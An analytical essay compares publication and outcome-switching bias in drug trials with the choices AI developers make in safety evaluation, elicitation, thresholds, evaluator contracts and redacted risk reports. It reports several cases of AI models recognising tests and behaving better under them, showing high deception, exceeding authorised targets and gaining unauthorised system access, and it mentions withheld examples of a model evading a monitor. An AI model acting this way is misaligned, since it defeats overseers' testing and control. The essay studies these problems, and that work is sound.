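Registration makes a trial's existence public before anyone knows its result. Evidence that this matters comes from publicly funded research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onwards.

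None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance, and all the later ones had. Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations and ruled out some. Placebo use was similar, at 60 percent of the earlier trials and 64 percent of the later ones. A withdrawal of industry support is also unlikely, because companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials.

The best clue is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in about half of these trials, close to the rate before 2000.

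However, that evidence is more about switching outcomes than about hiding trials. Kaplan and Irvin chose large NHLBI trials because nearly all of them are published whatever their results. They do not claim that registration caused the fall, and their study can't separate its effect from those of other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had taken a more direct part in running its trials. A company that tests its own product also has a stronger reason to get around the rules than a public institute does.

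Smaller comparisons are less encouraging. *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* found positive results in 67 percent of trials registered in advance and 73 percent of the rest, a difference that chance could explain. Among acupuncture trials, *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found positive results more often in those registered in advance, at 58 percent compared with 51 percent. Both studies compare trials from the same years, which avoids the main weakness of Kaplan and Irvin's study, but researchers who register voluntarily may differ from those who don't.

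Some trials are also still registered late or not at all. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 362 trials in stomach and liver journals from 2017 to 2021. Researchers registered 312 of them, but 63 of those only after the trial had begun, so 69 percent had a registration early enough to be a reliable check.

### Laws that require results

A registry entry shows that a trial exists but not what it found. Laws in the United States and the European Union therefore require sponsors to post results for many trials, whether or not a journal publishes them.

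The US law dates from 2007. It effectively came into force for all the trials it covers only in January 2018, according to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford. The government can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, if the sponsor ignores a notice for more than 30 days, but it has rarely done so. In 2022 Turner and colleagues estimated that it could have collected more than $5 billion in fines, and blamed a lack of political will. The FDA does not publicly track how many sponsors comply, so the Bennett Institute does so on its website.

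The FDA seems to be enforcing reporting rules more firmly. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) describes letters the agency sent in October 2026 to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, for failing to report results. The letters show sponsors that the agency checks, though two letters will not change the behaviour of a whole industry.

In Europe, sponsors post only 48 percent of trial results within the legal time limit, according to *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026), and the European Medicines Agency is introducing new enforcement measures. Some of the remaining results will appear late, which is much better than never, but a doctor choosing a drug this year can't use a result that appears in three years.

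Posted results do at least make spin harder, because the registry collects the figures for each planned outcome and leaves little room for argument. Another remedy, Registered Reports, would remove the incentive to hide a result. Under this model, a journal reviews the question and methods before the study begins and commits to publishing the results whatever they are. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but few major medical journals did.

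### How to look for missing trials

Turner's teams used methods that any patient reader can copy:

1. Search ClinicalTrials.gov and the World Health Organization's registry platform for the drug. Use its generic name and also the company's code for it, since a company may register early trials before the drug has a name. List every trial for the condition, with its size, doses and completion date.
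2. If the FDA has approved the drug, find the approval package in the agency's online database and open the medical and statistical reviews. These list the trials that the company submitted, including failures. Add any that the registries lack.
3. Look for an article on each trial in PubMed, the main free index of medical journals. Titles vary, so match the doses, the comparator, the trial's length and the number of patients in each group. Check whether one article combines several trials.
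4. For each trial without an article, see whether the registry has results. If it doesn't, check the Bennett Institute's website to find out whether they are overdue. Recent reviews of the drug may cite unpublished data, and the company may answer a direct question.
5. For each trial with an article, compare the first result in the abstract with the FDA's verdict on the primary outcome.

The second step finds the most, but the FDA's packages cover only approved drugs and the trials behind the application. They leave out most trials that a company runs after approval, and trials of uses that it never submitted, such as gabapentin for bipolar disorder. Files on rejected drugs have also been hard to get. That may change, because the FDA plans to release more of its complete response letters, which tell a company why the agency will not approve its drug as it stands (Studna, 2026, *FDA Releases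 Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*).

A reader who can't find the results of some trials can still estimate how much the missing results might matter. Suppose the registries list six trials of the heart pill, all of about the same size, and the four with published articles show an average reduction in heart attacks of 20 percent. If the other two found no effect, the average reduction for all six would be about 13 percent. If they found that the pill increased heart attacks by 20 percent, it would be about 7 percent. If the pill would still be worth taking at 7 percent, it is a fairly safe choice despite the missing results, but if it is worth taking only at 20 percent, the decision depends on two trials whose results nobody outside the company has seen.

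## AI safety testing: what the developer settles before there are results

A developer tests an AI model for danger before releasing it. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon, and others measure how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives users. Testers also check its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. The developer publishes results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. The developer also has a safety framework, a company policy that sets thresholds of ability and the protections each one requires.

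If only outsiders saw any score from these tests until testing ended, the developer would be in the same position as a drug company whose trial has a monitoring committee.

### What the firewall would block

A developer that sees scores as they arrive can rerun a test after an unwelcome result, reword the questions, or stop as soon as a score looks good. A better score is easy to get this way because a model's score can vary between runs and with small changes in wording. Suppose half of all reasonable wordings of a test would put a model below the danger threshold. A developer that picks one wording without seeing any scores has a 50 percent chance of a reassuring result, while one that can try five and report the best has a chance of about 97 percent.

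Something similar seems to happen with embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that computers can compare meanings. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) scored these models with many wordings of their instructions and found that most officially reported scores were above the median. In a test of dangerous abilities, the developer is instead tempted to choose the wording that brings out the least ability.

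The firewall would also stop a developer from retraining a model on the questions it had just failed and then repeating the test. But the developer would still know what it had learned during development, which comes before formal testing just as a drug company's early trials come before its large one. *One prompt is not enough* points out that a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development without intending to game the test.

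There is also evidence that gaming is less common than critics suspect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities separately from two groups of benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule). At least one of eight leading developers had publicised its results on each benchmark in the first group, and none had publicised results on those in the second. If developers tuned their models to the publicised benchmarks or reported them selectively, the models should look better on the first group, but any advantage was not statistically significant. This does not rule out a moderate effect, and the analysis concerned general ability, not safety.

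### What it would leave open

The developer makes at least six decisions before there is any score to hide. Each has a rough counterpart in a drug trial:

| Developer's decision | Closest decision in a drug trial |
| --- | --- |
| Which dangers to test, and with which tests | The endpoint |
| Which version of the model, with or without safeguards | Which patients enter |
| How much elicitation | The dose and the length of follow-up |
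| What baseline | The comparator |
| What score counts as dangerous | The non-inferiority margin |
| Who the evaluator is | Who runs and monitors the trial |

### Which dangers and which tests

A safety test can detect only the dangers it is designed to detect. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers' frameworks and most of the new laws on outside testing concentrate on catastrophes. It cites a draft bill that the developer Anthropic offered to the US Congress. Under the bill, the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. This focus is defensible because catastrophic risks should be found before they cause harm. But a hospital that wants to know whether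 a model gives bad advice to patients would learn little from such tests.

Outsiders often cannot see which tests a developer relies on. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those in industry said that their companies based decisions on internal tests, user logs and feedback rather than on published benchmarks. One doubted that a bad score on a published benchmark had any clear consequence. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is.

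The choice of tests can change the verdict even when every score is accurate. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests that its developer had chosen to report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, it was level with one released eight months earlier. Some of CAISI's scores show why, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for comparison:

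| Test | In DeepSeek's report? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (programming) | No | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 32% | 46% |

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, so the developer had not inflated that result. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing the scores, but it could still have picked tests on which it expected a Chinese model to do badly. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency may have a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap between the US and China has stayed roughly constant. Readers should treat CAISI's result somewhat like the result of a drug trial funded by a competitor.

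### Which version of the model

The model that testers examine may not be the one people use. In an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

Whether to test a model with its safeguards on depends on what the developer wants to learn. Testing without them shows what a thief or a skilled attacker could get out of the model, while testing with them shows what an ordinary user could. The results can differ a good deal. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 warns that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. Reporting only the result with safeguards would resemble testing a drug in low-risk patients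 and then selling it to everyone.

The way a user reaches the model can also affect how safely it responds. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where the system prompt (instructions that the developer adds to every conversation) includes safety instructions. Many benchmarks use the API, the connection through which other companies' software reaches the model. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues that such tests cannot show whether safety mechanisms work consistently in the product people use.

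A developer can also alter the product in ways a tester would not notice. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, Anthropic at first planned to modify some requests for help with building advanced AI models without telling the user. The company had disclosed the plan in the system card, and it dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after a strong public reaction. If it had kept the modifications secret, an outsider testing Fable 5's skill at AI research might have unknowingly measured their effect too.

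### How hard the testers try

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do, through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. Too little elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless, much as too low a dose makes an effective drug look weak.

Suppose a safety framework classes a model as dangerous if it can solve at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. Forty of the tasks are beyond the model. It has a 10 percent chance of solving each of the other 60 on any one attempt, and a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. With *k* independent attempts, the expected number of tasks solved is:

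*60 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ)*

| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks solved, on average | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | Not dangerous |
| 5 | 25 | Not dangerous |
| 10 | 39 | Not dangerous |
| 20 | 53 | Dangerous |
| 100 | 60 | Dangerous |

The model and the threshold are the same in every row. A developer that chooses ten attempts has not seen any results, so the firewall has nothing to block. But if its previous model solved 35 tasks with ten attempts, the developer could guess that the new one would probably solve fewer than 50.

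The right number of attempts to allow in a test depends on the danger. A hacker can let a program try 100 times and see at once whether it got in, so 100 attempts may be realistic. Someone following a model's instructions for making a toxin may get only a few tries, because each takes time and materials, and could be fatal.

Attempts are only one part of elicitation. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely causes are differences in the system prompt, in the software that lets a model use tools, and in how much text the model may process for each task. Testers can also use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to be helpful without training it to refuse. Usually only the developer can supply one.

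### What baseline

A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Suppose untrained people complete 20 percent of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure with only a search engine, 45 percent with last year's model and 50 percent with this year's. The new model raises the completion rate by 5 percentage points if the baseline is last year's model and by 30 if it is the search engine, and both figures are correct.

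Developers use several baselines, sometimes in the same system card. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research because it scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This reasoning is sound if the company was right that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold either. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with its own engineers and found it well below them. It used both baselines for Claude Opus 5, which it found about as capable as Mythos 5 but not close to replacing its researchers.

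Comparing each model with the one before can go wrong in the same way as a chain of non-inferiority trials, in which each drug may be slightly worse than the last. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk, meaning the risk from the model's own harmful behaviour, as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. One such increase may be harmless, but after ten, a model could be far riskier than the first even though each comparison looked reassuring.

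An older model can also be an easy one to beat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI built the test after an incident in July 2026, when its models attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the target in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Because OpenAI designed the test around a known failure, an earlier model is a weak comparator, though the improvement may be real. A reader would also need to know whether Astra ran without safeguards and how many cases were tested, since zero in 100 cases would still be consistent with a true rate of 3 percent.

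### What score counts as dangerous

The developer also defines what counts as dangerous, and the definitions leave room for judgement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines a model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability as one that can find and exploit unknown security flaws "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. Honest testers could disagree about how many systems count as "many".

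Anthropic has one capability level for models that can help make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and another for models that can help create new ones (CB-2). The company judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this ["a much less clear judgment"](Anthropic) than for earlier models.

The answer depends on how skilled an expert the model has to match. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for the later Mythos 5.1, describes a consensus among testers that the model came close to a "knowledgeable specialist" but was not a "world-leading expert". If the threshold had been set at the specialist's level, the decision would have been much closer. The tests may also be out of date. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside researchers, found no automated test for CB-2 newer than one from May 2026 and urged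 Anthropic to develop new ones with third parties.

A company that misses its margin in a non-inferiority trial may have no product to sell, but an AI developer whose model crosses a threshold can often release it anyway, with stronger protections. OpenAI did so with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level, and Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 heavy biological safeguards although it judged the model had not reached CB-2. The option to release weakens the incentive to set thresholds too high but does not remove it, because safeguards cost money and annoy customers.

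### Who the evaluator is

A developer can hire its own evaluator, just as a sponsor picks and pays its monitoring committee. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to test its models from inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it thinks pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic's fees, but as the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it has its own reasons to want Claude to look safe.

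*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes contractors, which it calls second parties, from third parties, which have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. By that standard, Accenture is a second party. Anthropic has since given similar access to METR, a nonprofit that will publish its own risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods.

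An evaluator can favour a client without meaning to. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to simulate two companies that sell training data to developers and also rank their models. Each model wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on each set. Both models then judged the two copies' answers to about 800 new questions. Claude preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers 61 percent of the time, while GPT-4o preferred the same copy 49 percent of the time. Neither judge had seen the test questions or had any money at stake. But the judges were AI models, and they compared the general quality of answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to human evaluators or safety tests.

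### Where a model differs from a drug

Most safety tests have no randomised comparison. In a drug trial, a faulty blood test affects both groups, so much of the error cancels out when researchers compare them. A model usually gets a single score, and any fault in the test directly affects that score. The exception is a study that randomly assigns people to attempt a task with the model or with only a search engine, but such studies are slow and need many volunteers.

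A developer can also train a model towards a known test. A drug company cannot change its molecule to suit a trial's endpoint, but a developer can retrain a model within days. *The Benchmark Trap* describes a suspicion that developers choose training examples closely resembling SWE-Bench, so that a high score partly reflects memory. A model could likewise learn to refuse the questions on a safety test but still answer similar ones.

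Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. Apollo Research found signs of this in 58 percent of scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 22 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.1, according to FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Labs Begin Cross-Evaluating Safety Measures as Model Awareness Issues Emerge*. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of situations it thinks are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 22 percent of the tests, its measured misbehaviour rate will be 7.8 percent. If it recognises 58 percent, the rate will be 4.2 percent. The model would seem much safer although its behaviour in real use had not changed. A firewall that hides the scores from the developer would not help, because the model could still recognise the test.

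### Whether developers' results differ from outsiders'

It is reasonable to suspect bias in AI developers' safety tests, but nobody has yet measured it as Lundh and colleagues measured sponsor bias in drug trials. There seems to be no study that compares the developer's safety results with an outsider's for many models and measures the average gap.

The closest thing to a proper comparison is CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which covers one model and measures ability, not safety. Its results resemble the clinical pattern in that the score on the shared test is accurate, but the gap depends on which tests are counted. CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, also uses CAISI's own tests and the developer's results, and it examines safeguards. Enough reports of this kind would make a proper comparison possible.

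Published scores are hard to compare because testers measure different things. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) collected seven indicators for ten AI systems from developers' documents and independent benchmarks, and had to estimate 13 of the 70 values. The systems had similar ability but differed widely in resistance to repeated attacks, with scores from 0.15 to 0.52 (higher is better). The paper warns that putting the scores on one scale does not make the underlying tests equivalent.

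In a few cases a developer and an outsider have examined the same model or evidence:

- Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was well below its engineers at automated AI research, and reported that METR's testing was consistent with this.
- Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR had seen additional non-public material.
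- OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. OpenAI's reasoning models did as well as Anthropic's or better on alignment tests, FoxxeLabs reports, while its general-purpose models raised concerns about misuse.

These cases include one agreement, one disagreement and one result that made a rival look good. They are too few and too different to show an average bias.

Research on conflicts of interest in AI has mostly counted ties to industry. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 28 percent of 58,687 papers about language processing had an author from industry, as did more than a third of those from 2024. It did not test whether those papers reached more favourable results.

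### Why developers test their own models

Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They know how they trained a model and where it failed during training, and they can see how people use it. They can make and test a helpful-only variant without letting a dangerous model leave the company. Some of the relevant information would help attackers or competitors, so Anthropic shares it with selected evaluators rather than the public.

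Kalkar and colleagues estimate that a leading developer's releases are about two months apart on average, and describe outside evaluators who had very little time to test. An outsider who gets a week with an unfamiliar model may elicit less from it than its developer could, and so make it look safer than it is.

Some of these advantages exist only because developers limit outsiders' access and time. There is also a stronger case for developers running the tests than for developers setting the standard. Knowing a model well helps a developer find its most dangerous abilities, but doesn't give the developer special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept.

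### What can restrain these decisions

Kalkar and colleagues propose independent verification organisations, licensed expert bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria. Their proposal combines three remedies that apply before there are any scores.

The evaluator would write a plan naming the question, the version of the model, its intended use, the methods and the evidence needed. It would record the plan before testing, justify any later change, and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. Such a plan resembles a trial protocol, and would leave a developer much less room to choose a convenient version or number of attempts. A drug company can safely publish its protocol, but an AI test has to be secret as well as fixed, because a developer that reads the questions can train on them. CAISI came close to this when it evaluated DeepSeek, because it committed to its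 tests in advance and two of them were not public.

Outsiders would also choose the tests. Lawmakers would decide which risks need independent evaluation, a standards body would set minimum requirements, and the evaluator would design the tests. Germany's Federal Joint Committee similarly names the right comparator for a new drug, but fewer and fewer companies have used it. An AI evaluator would have more influence, because the test would have to follow a plan the evaluator had already written. A developer could not pass by withholding information, because the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient.

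Developers would pay for all this through compulsory fees into a pooled fund, but an independent administrator would choose an evaluator from competing bids. The evaluator would be paid for completing the work, whatever it found. A developer could object to an evaluator only over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. Kalkar and colleagues want to avoid what happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

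One of their models is the fee that drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the FDA's reviews of their products. The company does not choose the reviewer, but it still picks the trial's comparator, endpoint and patients. Changing who pays for AI safety testing would therefore do little unless the evaluator also wrote the test plan.

The proposal has practical weaknesses, several of which the paper acknowledges. Most of the bodies it needs do not exist or have no mandate for this work. Qualified evaluators are few, and many belong to the same community as developers' staff. For some dangers nobody has a validated test, so an independent evaluator would have to rely on judgement, as developers do now. The people who wrote the paper also work for organisations in the evaluation field, which could gain from a law requiring evaluations.

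California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators apply for official recognition, but developers don't have to hire one. Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly audits for catastrophic risks by financially independent auditors, starting in 2028. At one release every two months, a leading developer will have released about half a dozen more models by then.

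## AI safety testing: what the developer decides once results exist

When a model's safety tests end, the firewall opens and the developer receives every score. It then decides which results to publish, in how much detail and in what words. Its contracts with outside evaluators determine what those evaluators may add. A drug company makes similar decisions after a trial, but a regulator decides whether its drug can go on sale. An AI developer still largely decides for itself whether to release its model.

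### Publishing the best of twenty versions

The closest thing to a measurement of selective publication in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by ability and popularity, not safety. Users see two anonymous models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one, and a model's score depends on those votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some developers could privately enter many versions of a model, look at the scores and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions this way before it released Llama 4.

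The paper estimates the gain by simulating a family of model versions with an average score of 1,200. A developer that enters 20 versions and keeps the best can expect a score about 50 points higher than one that does no private testing. On the Arena's scale, an extra 50 points means winning about 57 of every 100 votes against an otherwise evenly matched model, instead of 50. In the simulation, a developer whose models are worse on average can enter several versions and overtake a rival that enters only one.

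Most of the gain comes from the first few versions. If scores follow a bell curve and 20 versions yield a gain of 50 points, two versions yield about 15 points, five about 31 and fifty about 60.

How much of this is bias depends on why the versions' scores differ. If the top-scoring version is better and the developer releases it, users get a better model and the score describes it fairly. But the published score is too high if the versions are equally good and one was lucky. The simulation does not show how much of the gain in practice is luck. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete in the ranking, so they had an interest in the result.

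The same arithmetic would apply to a safety test. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model, each of which misbehaves in 5 percent of situations, and tests each version in 200 situations. A version will fail 10 times on average, but the counts will vary by chance, and the best of the five will typically have six or seven failures. The developer releases that version and reports that it misbehaves about 3 percent of the time. A firewall that opens after the fifth test doesn't help, because the developer still sees all five results before choosing. Testing the chosen version again on new situations would bring the figure back to about 5 percent. Nobody has shown that a developer has done this with a safety test, but outsiders would have no way of noticing.

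### A reviewer who saw more than the public

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers its models up to 15 July. The section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company had called the risk very low in February.

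Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), checked that section and call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains more than the public one, but none of the wider access that the company has since given METR.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Reassurance based on limited ability also stops holding as models improve, whereas reassurance based on good safeguards might carry over to the next model.

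The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the examples, since describing how a model evaded a monitor could help someone do it again. But a company can keep such examples secret and still lower its public assessment of how well the monitoring works to account for them. If it doesn't, the omission misleads readers as much as it would have without a good reason.

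A results firewall would have changed little here. It might have stopped Anthropic from adjusting a test after a bad score, if it ever did, but much of the report's case does not come from scored tests. One claim relies partly on experience with earlier models and partly on how the company trained the current ones, which nobody can hide from the company itself. Anthropic also decided what to leave out of the public version when it already had the evidence, and by then even a firewall would have let it see the results.

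### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report's discussion of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research also shows how much wording can matter. This speedup could become dangerous if models improve faster than safety measures do. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two.

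METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", though both are accurate. The difference is like that between reporting that a drug trial "did not reach significance" and reporting its p-value of 0.051, except that here the less alarming phrase suited the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

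Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, relied partly on a survey of how staff used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, in which a single answer could matter. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It eventually agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

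An outsider with access to the data caught the first problem through a private version and the second through non-public material. Someone who read only the published report could not have caught either problem.

### What an evaluator may publish

What such an outsider may tell the public depends on a contract. METR's recent agreements with developers differ a good deal:

| METR's work | Evidence it could use | Companies' power over publication | Outcome |
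| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | Information on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Could withdraw partway | METR noted redactions that were important to its conclusions |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | The private report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had | Conclusions published, most of the best evidence redacted |

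The right to withdraw before publication is the most troubling item. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents results from all four companies, but a company that expected an embarrassing finding could have left before the report came out. In some of the Danish drug trials, the sponsor had a similar right to stop the trial for any reason.

Anthropic had the most power over the October review, including a veto over its publication, but used little of it. METR made small changes after the company commented, but none to its conclusions. The review's harsh verdict is therefore some evidence that Anthropic did not use its veto to protect itself. That evidence covers only this review, because the public would never have seen one that the company vetoed.

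In November Anthropic had less power but redacted far more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had seen much more of the company's data this time, so there was more to redact. An evaluator with wider access can reach a better-informed conclusion but may be able to explain less of it.

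METR dealt with this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are but cannot judge the evidence for themselves. This is a considerable loss because another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

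The newer terms are still an improvement. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators at Anthropic now have access comparable to an employee's and can publish their conclusions without a veto. In November OpenAI began a similar arrangement with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* outlines the protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, which include periods for "responsible disclosure". Such a period usually gives a company time to fix a fault before others learn of it. This is sensible for a security flaw, but a long delay would be less defensible for a finding about a model people are already using.

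Kalkar and colleagues note that tension over publication already threatens these evaluators' independence. A contract can also influence an evaluator without anyone invoking it. METR needs Anthropic's consent for access, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to choose its words carefully. METR's published criticisms suggest that it has not been very timid so far.

### The model OpenAI did not release

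A developer's own tests can also lead it to act against its commercial interest. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

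This is evidence that developers don't always find a way to pass their own tests. OpenAI had set a standard, the model failed it, and the company gave up a release that it presumably expected to make money from. It could have looked for an easier test instead.

OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it that day, which is less reassuring. The company might have announced it anyway, but the public can't know. Staff might also still use a shelved model inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users".

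Developers have published other findings that make them look bad:

- OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* disclosed that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited access to the internet.
- Anthropic's August report revealed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. The Next Web puts the number of chats at 133 million.
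- Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was wrong.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists further admissions from the August report, including one about unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. He credits Anthropic for such disclosures, provided "they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

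That condition is impossible to check from the disclosures alone. Suppose one developer gets alarming results for four models in a year. It publicly shelves one and releases the other three without mentioning what it found. A second developer gets one alarming result and publicly shelves that model. Both appear to have tested honestly and shelved one model, although the first hid three of its four alarming results. Turner's team could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a list of them, but nobody has such a list for AI safety tests.

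A disclosure is more informative when it includes the number of cases examined. Anthropic's first search for its security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, the company discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case of similar severity. The larger count makes it much harder to argue that the four were selected from a larger number of similar incidents. However, Anthropic did the searching itself and used Claude to review the flagged transcripts. It might never have found the fourth incident if it had not been preparing to show its records to an outsider.

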